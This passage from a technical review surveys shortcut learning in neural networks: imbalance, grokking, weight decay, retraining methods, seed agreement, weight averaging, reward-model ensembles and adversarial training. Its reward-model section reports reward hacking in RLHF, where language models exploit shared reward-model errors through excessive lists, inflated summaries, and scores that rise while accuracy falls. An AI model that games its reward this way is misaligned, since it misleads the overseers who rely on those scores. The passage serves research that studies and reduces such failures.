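Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, studied a task in which the intended feature, rather than the shortcut, sometimes disappeared. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even, and it matched the label in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training examples.

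To test for the intended rule, they used 2,048 lists on which the shortcut always gave the wrong answer. They tested each network every 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and counted a run as successful if the network classified all of these lists correctly in at least one check. The table gives the share of successful runs out of 30 for networks with different numbers of layers and attention heads (the components that select which parts of the input to read).

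| Network | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

A stronger shortcut therefore made the larger networks more likely to learn the intended rule and the smallest one less likely. Chou and Hoang attribute the improvement to saturation, meaning that at a ratio of 0.9 the network quickly fits the majority examples, and the minority examples then contribute most of the gradient. In two-layer, two-head networks, the minority's gradient ended up about 17 times as large as the majority's. In one-layer, one-head networks it was still about 9 times as large, yet none of them stopped relying on the shortcut, so a large minority gradient is not enough on its own. The researchers suggest that a second layer lets the network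 compute the intended rule while the first still computes the shortcut.

These networks seem to have displaced the shortcut more than the Boolean ones did. Among two-layer, two-head networks trained at a ratio of 0.9, those that found the rule ended with 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% for those that did not. Attention measures how much the network uses the largest number, but that number's parity could still be decodable.

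The benefit of imbalance conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' finding that stronger correlations delay learning of the intended feature, possibly because Chou and Hoang trained on a fixed set of 16,384 lists, whereas the Boolean networks received new examples at every step. A ratio of 0.5 is also a special case in which the largest number carries no information about the label, so the comparison is between a useful cue and a useless one. The effect of depth is less general than the effect of the ratio. When the label was the sum's remainder after division by 3 and the shortcut was the largest number's remainder, a one-layer network had the highest success rate, at 50%, and no two-layer network exceeded 27%. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence for the mechanism as correlational.

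The most direct evidence about stability comes from runs with stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With a decay of 0.4 instead of 0.1, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs at a ratio of 0.9 reached the intended rule. Fifteen of these then fell back to nearly the shortcut's performance, while the other 6 kept the rule. In those 15 runs the intended solution was the unstable one, so keeping whatever lasted until the end of training would have selected the shortcut. Some runs with weaker decay also regressed, so the success rates in the table overstate how many networks finished with the intended rule.

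### Grokking

Weight decay has the opposite effect in grokking, where a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves sharply. Power and colleagues first described grokking in networks trained on small arithmetic tasks. The network first memorises the training examples, then replaces that solution with a general rule.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this as a competition between two circuits, or parts of the network that can each produce the answer. Three conditions together are enough for grokking:

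- The network can fit the training data with either a memorising circuit or a general one, and only the general circuit works on new data.
- The general circuit is more efficient, which means that it produces equally confident answers with a smaller weight norm (the overall size of the weights).
- The network learns the general circuit more slowly.

The logistic loss falls as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers, which requires larger weights, while weight decay pushes all weights towards zero. Together they favour the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces a given output with a smaller weight norm. In a simple two-layer network, doubling all the weights quadruples the output. If the memorising circuit needs a norm of 20 to produce a given output and the general circuit needs 10, the general circuit produces four times that output at a norm of 20. Training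 can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though both already classify every training example correctly.

Varma and colleagues built a small simulation with adjustable versions of the two circuits. It reproduced grokking when all three conditions held. When they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one, the general circuit never grew.

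A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because it has to store each new example, while the efficiency of a general rule stays the same. The researchers inferred that the two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and they tested two consequences. In the first, which they call ungrokking, a network that had already generalised went back to memorising when they continued training it on a much smaller part of the data. In the second, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size improved on test data late in training, but only to 83% accuracy.

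According to *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), once a network has fitted its training data, training follows the path that reduces the weight norm fastest while the training loss stays at zero. The paper's simplest example is a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, trained on a single case with inputs of 1, 1 and 1 and an answer of 3. Any three weights that add up to 3 fit this case. With weight decay, the model first reaches one of these combinations and then drifts to weights of about 1, 1 and 1, which have the smallest norm and correctly add any three numbers.

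This drift is slow because it depends on weight decay alone. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, shows that in linear models, only weight decay still changes the weights once the training predictions stop changing, so the delay is proportional to 1/(learning rate × decay). *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports the same scaling for networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) and finds that the networks keep developing useful features after fitting the training data.

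Too little or too much weight decay prevents the transition. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested this on modular arithmetic, with ten runs per setting. All runs generalised at decays from 0.1 to 1.0, and the average time to generalise fell from 12,700 steps at 0.1 to 2,100 at 1.0. No runs generalised at 0.01 or below, three did at 2.0, and none did at 5.0. The runs with weak decay may have needed more time, whereas strong decay can prevent a network from fitting the data at all.

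A model by Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, shows how decay can suppress the intended feature in particular. The input contains one core feature, which determines the label exactly but has a small amplitude ε, and many noise features, which the model can use to memorise the training labels. With a squared-error loss, the contribution of the core feature to the final output is

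1 − decay/(εq), or zero if this is negative,

where q is roughly the share of the variation in the training labels that the noise features cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, q is about 0.1. If ε is 0.01, a decay of 0.0001 leaves the core feature with 90% of its full contribution, and a decay of 0.001 removes it entirely. If ε is 0.1, the model can tolerate ten times as much decay. A feature with a small amplitude needs large weights, which decay penalises. Hermann and colleagues' experiments on availability suggest that the intended feature will often be the one with the smaller amplitude.

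Grokking also occurs without weight decay in this model. The squared-error loss reduces the weights on the noise features as the core feature's contribution grows. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weight norm kept rising, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) concludes from similar results that grokking does not require a falling norm. However, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) supports earlier work that treats weight decay as a main driver. These findings are compatible if weight decay is one of several mechanisms that can cause a network to replace a memorised solution.

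The general solution is not always permanent either. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) continued training for about ten million steps and found that test accuracy later fell in networks that had generalised. A small amount of weight decay greatly reduced this decline.

### Whether decay removes shortcuts

Grokking replaces memorisation, but a shortcut differs from memorisation in efficiency, the condition that matters most. A shortcut covers all the majority examples with the same weight norm, however many there are. Only the minority examples require memorisation. By Varma and colleagues' argument, a network that combines a shortcut with memorised exceptions should become less efficient as the number of exceptions grows, so weight decay might eventually favour the intended feature in a large enough dataset. Without exceptions,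 the weight norm the shortcut needs doesn't grow with the dataset, so the argument gives no reason to expect weight decay to remove it.

The shortcut in Chou and Hoang's task, finding the parity of the largest number, probably also takes less computation than finding the parity of a sum of five numbers. That would explain why stronger decay returned so many networks to the shortcut, although the researchers did not establish this as the cause.

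Experiments with images provide little evidence that more weight decay removes shortcuts. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, put a coloured border around small photographs and matched its colour to the label in 95% of the training images. They expected moderate decay to make the network rely on the object instead of the border. On photographs without borders, accuracy was 58–69% with weak decay, 55–58% with moderate decay and 26–44% with strong decay. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* also found, across several image and language tasks, that strong regularisation (penalties such as weight decay) and long training generally did not improve what networks learned about the intended feature.

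### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a network's early mistakes to find the minority examples:

1. Train a network in the usual way for a limited number of epochs, T.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on all the data, with each of the collected examples repeated a fixed number of times.

With 900 majority and 100 minority examples, a first network that followed the shortcut perfectly would misclassify only the 100 minority examples. If each of these appeared nine times in the second network's training data, there would be equal numbers of both kinds, and the shortcut would no longer predict the label.

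The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy. Each combination of label and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, is a group, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the network classifies worst. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice raised it from 72.6% to 86.7%. The collected examples included 87.5% of the worst group, but that group made up only 19.1% of the collection. Some of the other examples helped because waterbirds of any kind are fairly rare in the dataset. Waterbirds on water are majority examples, but removing them from the collection lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points.

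Just Train Twice depends on when the first network learns the shortcut, not on whether the network retains it. There must be a point in training when the network has learned the shortcut but has not yet fitted the exceptions. On Waterbirds, stopping between 40 and 60 epochs worked well, and stopping much earlier or later made the collected examples less informative.

Choosing that moment requires the kind of labels that the method is meant to make unnecessary. Liu and colleagues chose T and the other settings using a small validation set labeled for both bird and background. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%, lower than ordinary training achieves when its settings are chosen by worst-group accuracy.

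The method fails when no stopping time is suitable. Qiu and colleagues built image pairs in which the intended feature was cat or dog and the shortcut was car or truck, so the shortcut was also fairly hard to learn. They measured how well the selected examples matched the true minority by dividing the number of examples in both sets by the number in either. This ratio stayed below 0.5 at every stopping time, and training a second network on the repeated examples did not improve worst-group accuracy. They argue that many standard benchmarks make the method look more reliable than it is because their shortcuts are much easier to learn than their intended features.

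### Retraining the last layer

If the network has already learned the intended feature, a second full training run may be unnecessary. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed Deep Feature Reweighting. The method trains a network normally, then replaces its last layer with a new one fitted to a small dataset in which every group is equally common. The earlier layers stay unchanged.

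Removing the backgrounds in Waterbirds provided evidence that this could work. A network trained with a 95% correlation between bird type and background scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 93.7% when the birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained without any birds on the wrong background scored 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on grey. Both networks could recognise the birds, but their last layers gave the background too much weight.

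The table compares the worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues report on four standard datasets. In CelebA, models predict whether a celebrity is blond, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, they predict how two sentences are related, with negation words as the shortcut. In CivilComments, they predict whether a comment is toxic, with mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut.

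| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Deep Feature Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 86.7% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 81.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.3% | 70.1% |

Deep Feature Reweighting assumes that the intended feature can be decoded from the last layer's input. The networks in the table had already trained on large collections of images or text, and may have learned the feature then. Qiu and colleagues note that such networks often contain the intended feature before they see the new task, and that networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights do not learn to recognise the birds.

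Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from random weights on stacked images, with a digit as the shortcut and a harder image as the intended feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of cases, they could decode the intended feature almost as well as from a network trained on that feature alone. When it always matched, they could still decode the intended feature if it was clothing or another digit, but not if it was cars and trucks, where the difference in difficulty was greatest. In Qiu and colleagues' harder pairs of cats, dogs and vehicles, retraining the last layer on balanced data raised the score for the intended feature from 0.375 to 0.55, while a network trained on balanced data from the start reached 0.70.

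The method also needs data that break the correlation. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no gain over ordinary training when the balance between groups was the same. Some earlier studies had found an improvement even when the retraining data were as unbalanced as the original training data, which suggested that retraining itself might remove the shortcut. Hill and colleagues also found that two variants that seemed to work without group labels balanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong.

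Qiu and colleagues found that retraining on the original correlated data with a heavy penalty on large weights helped somewhat, but much less than using balanced data. In their parity networks, the average last-layer weight of the shortcut neurons fell from 0.97 to 0.16 with correlated data and to 0.01 with balanced data. The neurons were unchanged in both cases, so the shortcut remained decodable.

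## Whether separate training runs agree on the same shortcut

A network may keep a shortcut throughout its training, while another network trained on the same data may never learn it. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. If shortcuts varied with the seed and intended features did not, engineers could train several networks and keep only the features they shared.

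### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score equally well on fresh data from the training source. They trained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying arbitrary details such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary test set does not cover. In every application, models with equivalent scores on the ordinary test set differed on the stress tests. Some networks that differed only in their seed relied on different shortcuts.

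In structural failures, by contrast, the training data themselves favour the shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and the ink may reflect information that is not visible in the photograph. The most accurate model for such photographs has to use the ink, so every well-trained run should have the same defect. The coloured digits also lead to a structural failure, because colour matches more of the training labels than shape does.

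Separate runs can agree on a feature even when the data are underspecified. In MNIST-CIFAR, every network relied on the digit and ignored the equally predictive photograph. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues found that when several features were equally simple, networks with different initial weights relied on different ones, and combining their predictions improved test accuracy. In another dataset, one feature was simpler than the rest but less predictive. Every network relied only on that feature and misclassified the same examples, so combining their predictions did not help.

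### One hundred BERTs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much training runs vary in BERT, an early language model. They fine-tuned it 100 times on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the added classifier and the order of the examples. On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

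The researchers then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes three shortcuts:

- Lexical overlap: assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words.
- Subsequence: assume that it entails any unbroken string of its words.
- Constituent: assume that it entails any complete clause or phrase within it.

The table gives the accuracy of the 100 runs on pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

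| Pairs that defeat the shortcut | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all types | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Lexical overlap, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Lexical overlap, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence, all types | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent, all types | 3% | 13% | 24% |

Chance heavily influenced whether a run could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor." But almost every run failed on passive sentences and on the subsequence pairs. Keeping only what the 100 runs agreed on would have preserved the subsequence shortcut and discarded the ability to tell subject from object, which only some runs had.

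McCoy and colleagues suspected that runs would vary even more if the pretraining were repeated too. Later studies of pretraining found considerable agreement. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found largely stable results, with some exceptions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models with different seeds assign to the next word. These became more alike early in training and then diverged sharply. Later they slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in smaller ones.

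Separate runs also converged more reliably for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites evidence that language models can retain a fingerprint of their training seed, so some differences between runs last. These results provide little direct evidence about shortcuts, because two models that agree on the next word may use different features to predict it.

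### Unanimous agreement among six runs

Suppose engineers train six networks and keep a feature only if all six have learned it. If the runs are independent and each learns the feature with probability p, the engineers keep it with probability p⁶. The table also shows a looser rule, which keeps a feature if at least four of the six networks have learned it.

| Feature | Probability per run | All six | At least four |
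|---|---|---|---|
| Easy shortcut | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.998 |
| Occasional shortcut | 0.2 | 0.00006 | 0.017 |
| Intended feature | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.34 |

Requiring all runs to agree almost always removes the occasional shortcut, but the easy shortcut is then 47 times as likely to pass as the intended feature. With ten runs, it would be about 600 times as likely. The looser rule keeps the intended feature a third of the time and the easy shortcut almost always. No threshold makes the intended feature more likely to pass than the easy shortcut, because a feature that more runs learn is always more likely to pass.

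These probabilities are only illustrative, but an intended feature can easily fail such a test. Even at 77%, the highest success rate in Chou and Hoang's experiments, six independent runs would all find the intended rule only about a fifth of the time.

Runs that share a pretrained base are not independent. For example, one base model in five might predispose networks to a cue, so that each network fine-tuned from it learns the cue with probability 0.9, compared with 0.025 for any other base. Averaged over bases, a network learns the cue with probability 0.2, like the occasional shortcut in the table. The probability that six networks all learn the cue is 0.00006 if their bases are chosen separately, but 0.11 if they share a base, because a single unlucky choice then affects all six.

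If the base completely determined what the networks learned, six runs would provide no more evidence than one, and the pass rates would equal the single-run probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.5. Dependence between runs therefore makes the unanimity filter less likely to discard the intended feature, but also less effective at removing occasional shortcuts, which is the one thing it does well.

Shared data have a similar effect. Almost any large random sample from Waterbirds, for example, will contain the same correlation between bird and background. Separately collected datasets may not differ enough either. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that different question-answering datasets contain the same types of shortcuts.

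### Averaging the weights of several models

Engineers can also filter by agreement without identifying any features, by averaging the weights of several models, position by position, into a single new model. If fine-tuning raises a weight by 0.6 in all six of the models being averaged, the average also rises by 0.6, but if it raises the weight in only one and leaves it unchanged in the others, the average rises by only 0.1.

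Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, tested whether this removes shortcuts. They fine-tuned BERT models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and gave each model a different artificial shortcut by inserting special markers into some of the reviews. Three of the rules were:

- Token in context: the label depends on whether marker A or marker B appears together with a third marker, C.
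- Ordered pair: the label is negative if A comes before B, and positive otherwise.
- OR: the review contains two markers, and the label is negative only if both are A.

The altered reviews were a separate part of the training data, about a fifth the size of the rest. In the rest, the researchers inserted a random marker into a quarter of the reviews and kept the original labels. Each model therefore had to learn both the shortcut and the real task. Each model was trained until it scored above 95% on new reviews labelled by its shortcut.

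When Zaman and colleagues averaged a token-in-context model with an ordered-pair model, the averaged model lost both shortcuts but still classified ordinary reviews well. Averaging six models with six different shortcuts removed nearly all trace of the shortcuts, and the averaged model did slightly better on ordinary reviews than the individual models. A single model trained on all six datasets together lost only a few of the shortcuts, because each marker rule still held in the combined data.

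To test whether averaging favours the intended feature, Zaman and colleagues trained two more models that both learned the token-in-context shortcut. One also learned the ordered-pair rule, and the other also learned the OR rule. Averaging mostly removed the two rules that the models did not share, but the shared shortcut survived with a small drop in accuracy. The shared shortcut had no more to do with the sentiment of a review than the other two rules did, so it survived because both models had learned it.

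The same pattern appeared when they averaged models that had memorised text. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of which all three shared. Their measure of memorisation is 1.00 for the original GPT-2 and lower for a model that has memorised more. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own articles. The averaged model scored 0.66 on articles that only one copy had seen and 0.24 on the shared articles.

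Different models partly use the same weights for the same skill, which helps explain these results. The weights used by the token-in-context and ordered-pair models overlapped by 0.81 for ordinary reviews and 0.69 for their separate shortcuts, where 1 is complete overlap. This difference is moderate, so it doesn't fully explain why averaging removed the shortcuts so thoroughly.

These experiments gave the models different shortcuts by altering their training data, but runs that differ only in their seed will often share a shortcut. Nearly all of McCoy and colleagues' models, for example, shared the subsequence shortcut. Weight averaging also usually needs models with a common pretrained base, which makes the runs less independent, because networks trained separately from scratch tend to arrange their weights in incompatible ways.

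Models that share a base are not always compatible either. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found two groups among McCoy and colleagues' 100 models, those that use syntax and those that rely on word overlap. The groups occupy separate low-loss regions, so averaging models from both groups may produce a model with higher loss.

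### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble keeps its models separate and combines their outputs, which can reduce the harm from shortcuts without removing any of them. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) made versions of the digit task with either 32 colour cues per image or one. With 32 cues, different networks relied on different subsets, and an ensemble did better than its members when some of the cues failed. With one cue, the ensemble gave no improvement.

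Engineers use ensembles to make reward models more reliable. A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, the language model can learn to raise its score by exploiting the shortcut instead of giving better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking.

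In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied how much the members of an ensemble need to differ. They pretrained the language model T5 with five different seeds at each of three sizes. For every task, they fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. The pretraining seed determined both the initial weights and which sample of the text the model saw.

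The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed tended to overrate the same answers, and larger models still did this.

The researchers compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In one test, the largest reward models chose the best of many summaries, and a bigger reward model judged whether the choice was better than an ordinary summary. The choice was judged better 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% with different pretraining seeds. Reward hacking in RLHF was also rarest with different pretraining seeds.

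Weight averaging can improve reward models too. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged the weights of reward models fine-tuned from a common base with different settings and data orders. A language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Ramé and colleagues argue that each run memorises mislabelled comparisons differently, so averaging the weights reduces this memorisation, whereas averaging the outputs preserves it. Averaging more models delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

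### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues found several kinds of reward hacking that different pretraining seeds did not prevent:

- A chat assistant came to use lists in about half of its answers. Only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons contained lists, and people did not choose those answers more often.
- A summariser doubled the length of its summaries and copied more of the original text.
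- A summariser trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

The lists are especially informative because no obvious preference in the data explains them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can move a language model's answers far from the examples used to train the reward models, and that the reward models may all make the same mistake on such answers.

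Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for the effect of shared errors. If J models make errors of equal variance and with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. In one of their experiments, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured errors against another learned model, and noise in that model looks like an error that all four share.

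Disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If every member scores an answer two points too high, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting such an error requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how quickly the average of reward models from different training runs converges as their number grows. Averaging more models reduces errors that vary from run to run, but even the average over all possible runs contains any error they all share.

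Continued training can lead a model to exploit these errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems using scores from several evaluator models. Its accuracy improved at first, but later fell while the scores kept rising. Using several evaluators made the scores less erratic but did not prevent the collapse in accuracy.

The pretrained base model is one source of shared errors. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models based on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, while those based on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships. When the researchers trained both kinds on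 the same comparisons with the same settings, the difference narrowed early in training, then levelled off without disappearing.

About 100,000 comparisons largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not the difference between either of them and Qwen, a third model family. Another pair of reward models, trained by a method that preserves more of the base model's abilities, still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model than other reward models do. The members of an ensemble built only from Llama could therefore share a bias that adding Gemma would expose.

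Requiring runs to agree can remove a shortcut only if the runs differ in something that affects whether they learn it. Using different fine-tuning seeds can remove memorised errors and arbitrary choices between equally easy cues, and using different base models can also remove biases from pretraining. Neither helps much with an easy cue that the training data consistently reward. Ramé and colleagues note that human raters sometimes fall back on simple criteria such as length or politeness. If most raters do so, reward models trained on their judgments can all learn the same shortcut, whatever their seeds or base models.

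## Whether shortcuts survive noise and adversarial perturbation

A barely visible, deliberate change to an input that fools one network often fools others trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features that the networks share, meaning predictive features that such a change can reverse. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) describes the prevailing view at the time, that networks are vulnerable to these changes because they rely on spurious correlations. If so, training a network to resist small changes should also remove its shortcuts. The evidence differs for random input noise, worst-case input changes, and noise in the training procedure.

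### Brittle features and wrong features

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features carry real information. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and picked a new class for each at random. They then altered each photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to the new class, and changed its label to match. A person might see a dog labeled "cat". A second network trained on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and the 10% expected from guessing.

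In another version, the new class followed a fixed rule, so every dog might be labelled a cat. The visible object then predicted the training label perfectly but pointed to the wrong class on every ordinary test photograph. The network still classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly. In this dataset the visible object is a shortcut by the distribution-shift definition, even though it is a robust feature. A filter that kept only robust features would keep this shortcut and remove the brittle patterns, which generalise.

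A brittle feature can be spread over many pixels. Suppose a faint pattern makes 100 pixels brighter by 0.1 in one class and darker by 0.1 in the other, while each pixel also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. Classifying images by the average of these 100 pixels is then correct 97.7% of the time. An adversary who shifts every pixel by 0.1 can erase the pattern. But random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel mostly cancels in the average, so accuracy falls only to 97.5%. The colour of a red or green digit would survive both the adversarial shift and the random noise.

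*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good representations from truly useful features alone.

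A shortcut can also have a brittle component. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that networks trained on ordinary adversarial perturbations focused heavily on spurious backgrounds. So the perturbations must have contained information about the backgrounds, even though replacing a whole background takes a large change.

### Adversarial training in a linear example

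Adversarial training fits a network to the worst permitted version of each input. It minimises the average over the training data of

max over δ of loss(x + δ, y),

where x is the input, y is the label and δ is the change. In practice, the algorithm first moves each input a few steps in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the weights using the altered inputs.

The budget ε limits the size of δ, which can be measured in several ways. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single coordinate. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes.

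Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. An intended feature always equals y, while a shortcut equals 5y in 80% of examples and −5y in the rest. The mean strength of a feature is the average of its value times y, which is 1 for the intended feature and 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 for the shortcut. An adversary who can shift each feature by 1 against the label reduces these strengths to 0 and 2.

The intended feature is now zero on every example, so giving it weight does not reduce the loss, and even slight weight decay would remove that weight. The remaining classifier follows the shortcut, so it is right 80% of the time, with or without the attack, and wrong on every minority example. Without an adversary, the intended feature alone would have been right every time. If the two features' strengths were swapped, the same procedure would remove the shortcut instead.

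The form of the limit on the perturbation also affects which features a model uses. In a linear model, the worst change lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ limit, the square root of the sum of their squares for ℓ2, and the largest absolute weight for ℓ1. Suppose one model puts a weight of 2 on one feature, and another puts a weight of 1 on each of two features. All three attacks lower the first model's score by 2ε. The second model's score falls by 2ε under an ℓ∞ attack, but only by about 1.4ε under ℓ2 and ε under ℓ1. Training with ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks therefore favors models that spread their weight over more features, including spurious ones.

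### Evidence that adversarial training strengthens shortcuts

Moayeri and colleagues analyse linear regression on normally distributed features, where only the core features affect the target. They prove that the adversarial loss equals

0.36σ² + (0.80σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

where σ² is the mean squared error on unaltered inputs and ‖θ‖ is the measure of the weights that corresponds to the limit. Because the second term penalises ‖θ‖, the most accurate weights no longer give the lowest loss.

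The researchers then solved cases with two core features and three spurious ones. With ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, a larger budget shifted more of the weight to the spurious features. With ℓ∞ attacks, this happened only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. For ℓ1, the spurious features' share of the squared weight levelled off at their share of all the features, so six spurious features out of ten would end up with 60%. The analysis assumes that data is unlimited and that the core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, such as a bird and its background.

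For evidence from real images, Moayeri and colleagues examined 20 image classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Half had trained against ℓ2 attacks and half against ℓ∞ attacks, with five budgets for each. Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, from 75.8% to 56.1% for one network at the largest ℓ2 budget, so a plain comparison of accuracy on unusual images would be misleading. The researchers used five datasets:

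- ObjectNet shows household objects in unfamiliar positions and settings. Accuracy fell by more than the loss of ordinary accuracy would explain. On images with added noise or blur, which leave the background correlations intact, it fell roughly in proportion.
- In ImageNet-9, researchers can replace each background with one from the same class or from a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two measures reliance on backgrounds. It was larger than in normally trained networks for nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models.
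- On Waterbirds, the difference between majority and minority accuracy was larger for all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models. Only the last layer of each network had trained on the birds.
- In RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet, the researchers added noise separately to the main object and to the rest of the image. Training with ℓ2 attacks made networks relatively less sensitive to the object in both datasets. Training with ℓ∞ attacks did so only in RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes instead of a thousand narrow ones.

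The effect could be large. Switching to random backgrounds in ImageNet-9 removed 18.9% of the accuracy of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with the largest ℓ2 budget, compared with 9.7% for a normally trained network.

Moayeri and colleagues also found that, contrary to the prevailing view, a shortcut can make a network more resistant to adversarial attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 photographs slightly red or green, depending on the class, and trained networks in the usual way. The stronger the correlation between tint and class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same correlation.

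The ℓ∞ results are less consistent than the ℓ2 results. In some larger networks, ℓ∞ training even seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds. The apparent reduction may be partly because less accurate networks have less accuracy to lose, but the theory does not explain it.

### When worst-case changes weaken a shortcut

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identify conditions under which ℓ∞ attacks do reduce reliance on a shortcut. They simplify adversarial training to two stages, first training a linear classifier on unaltered data and then training a second on inputs altered to mislead the first. They compare the two classifiers on test data where the shortcut carries no information.

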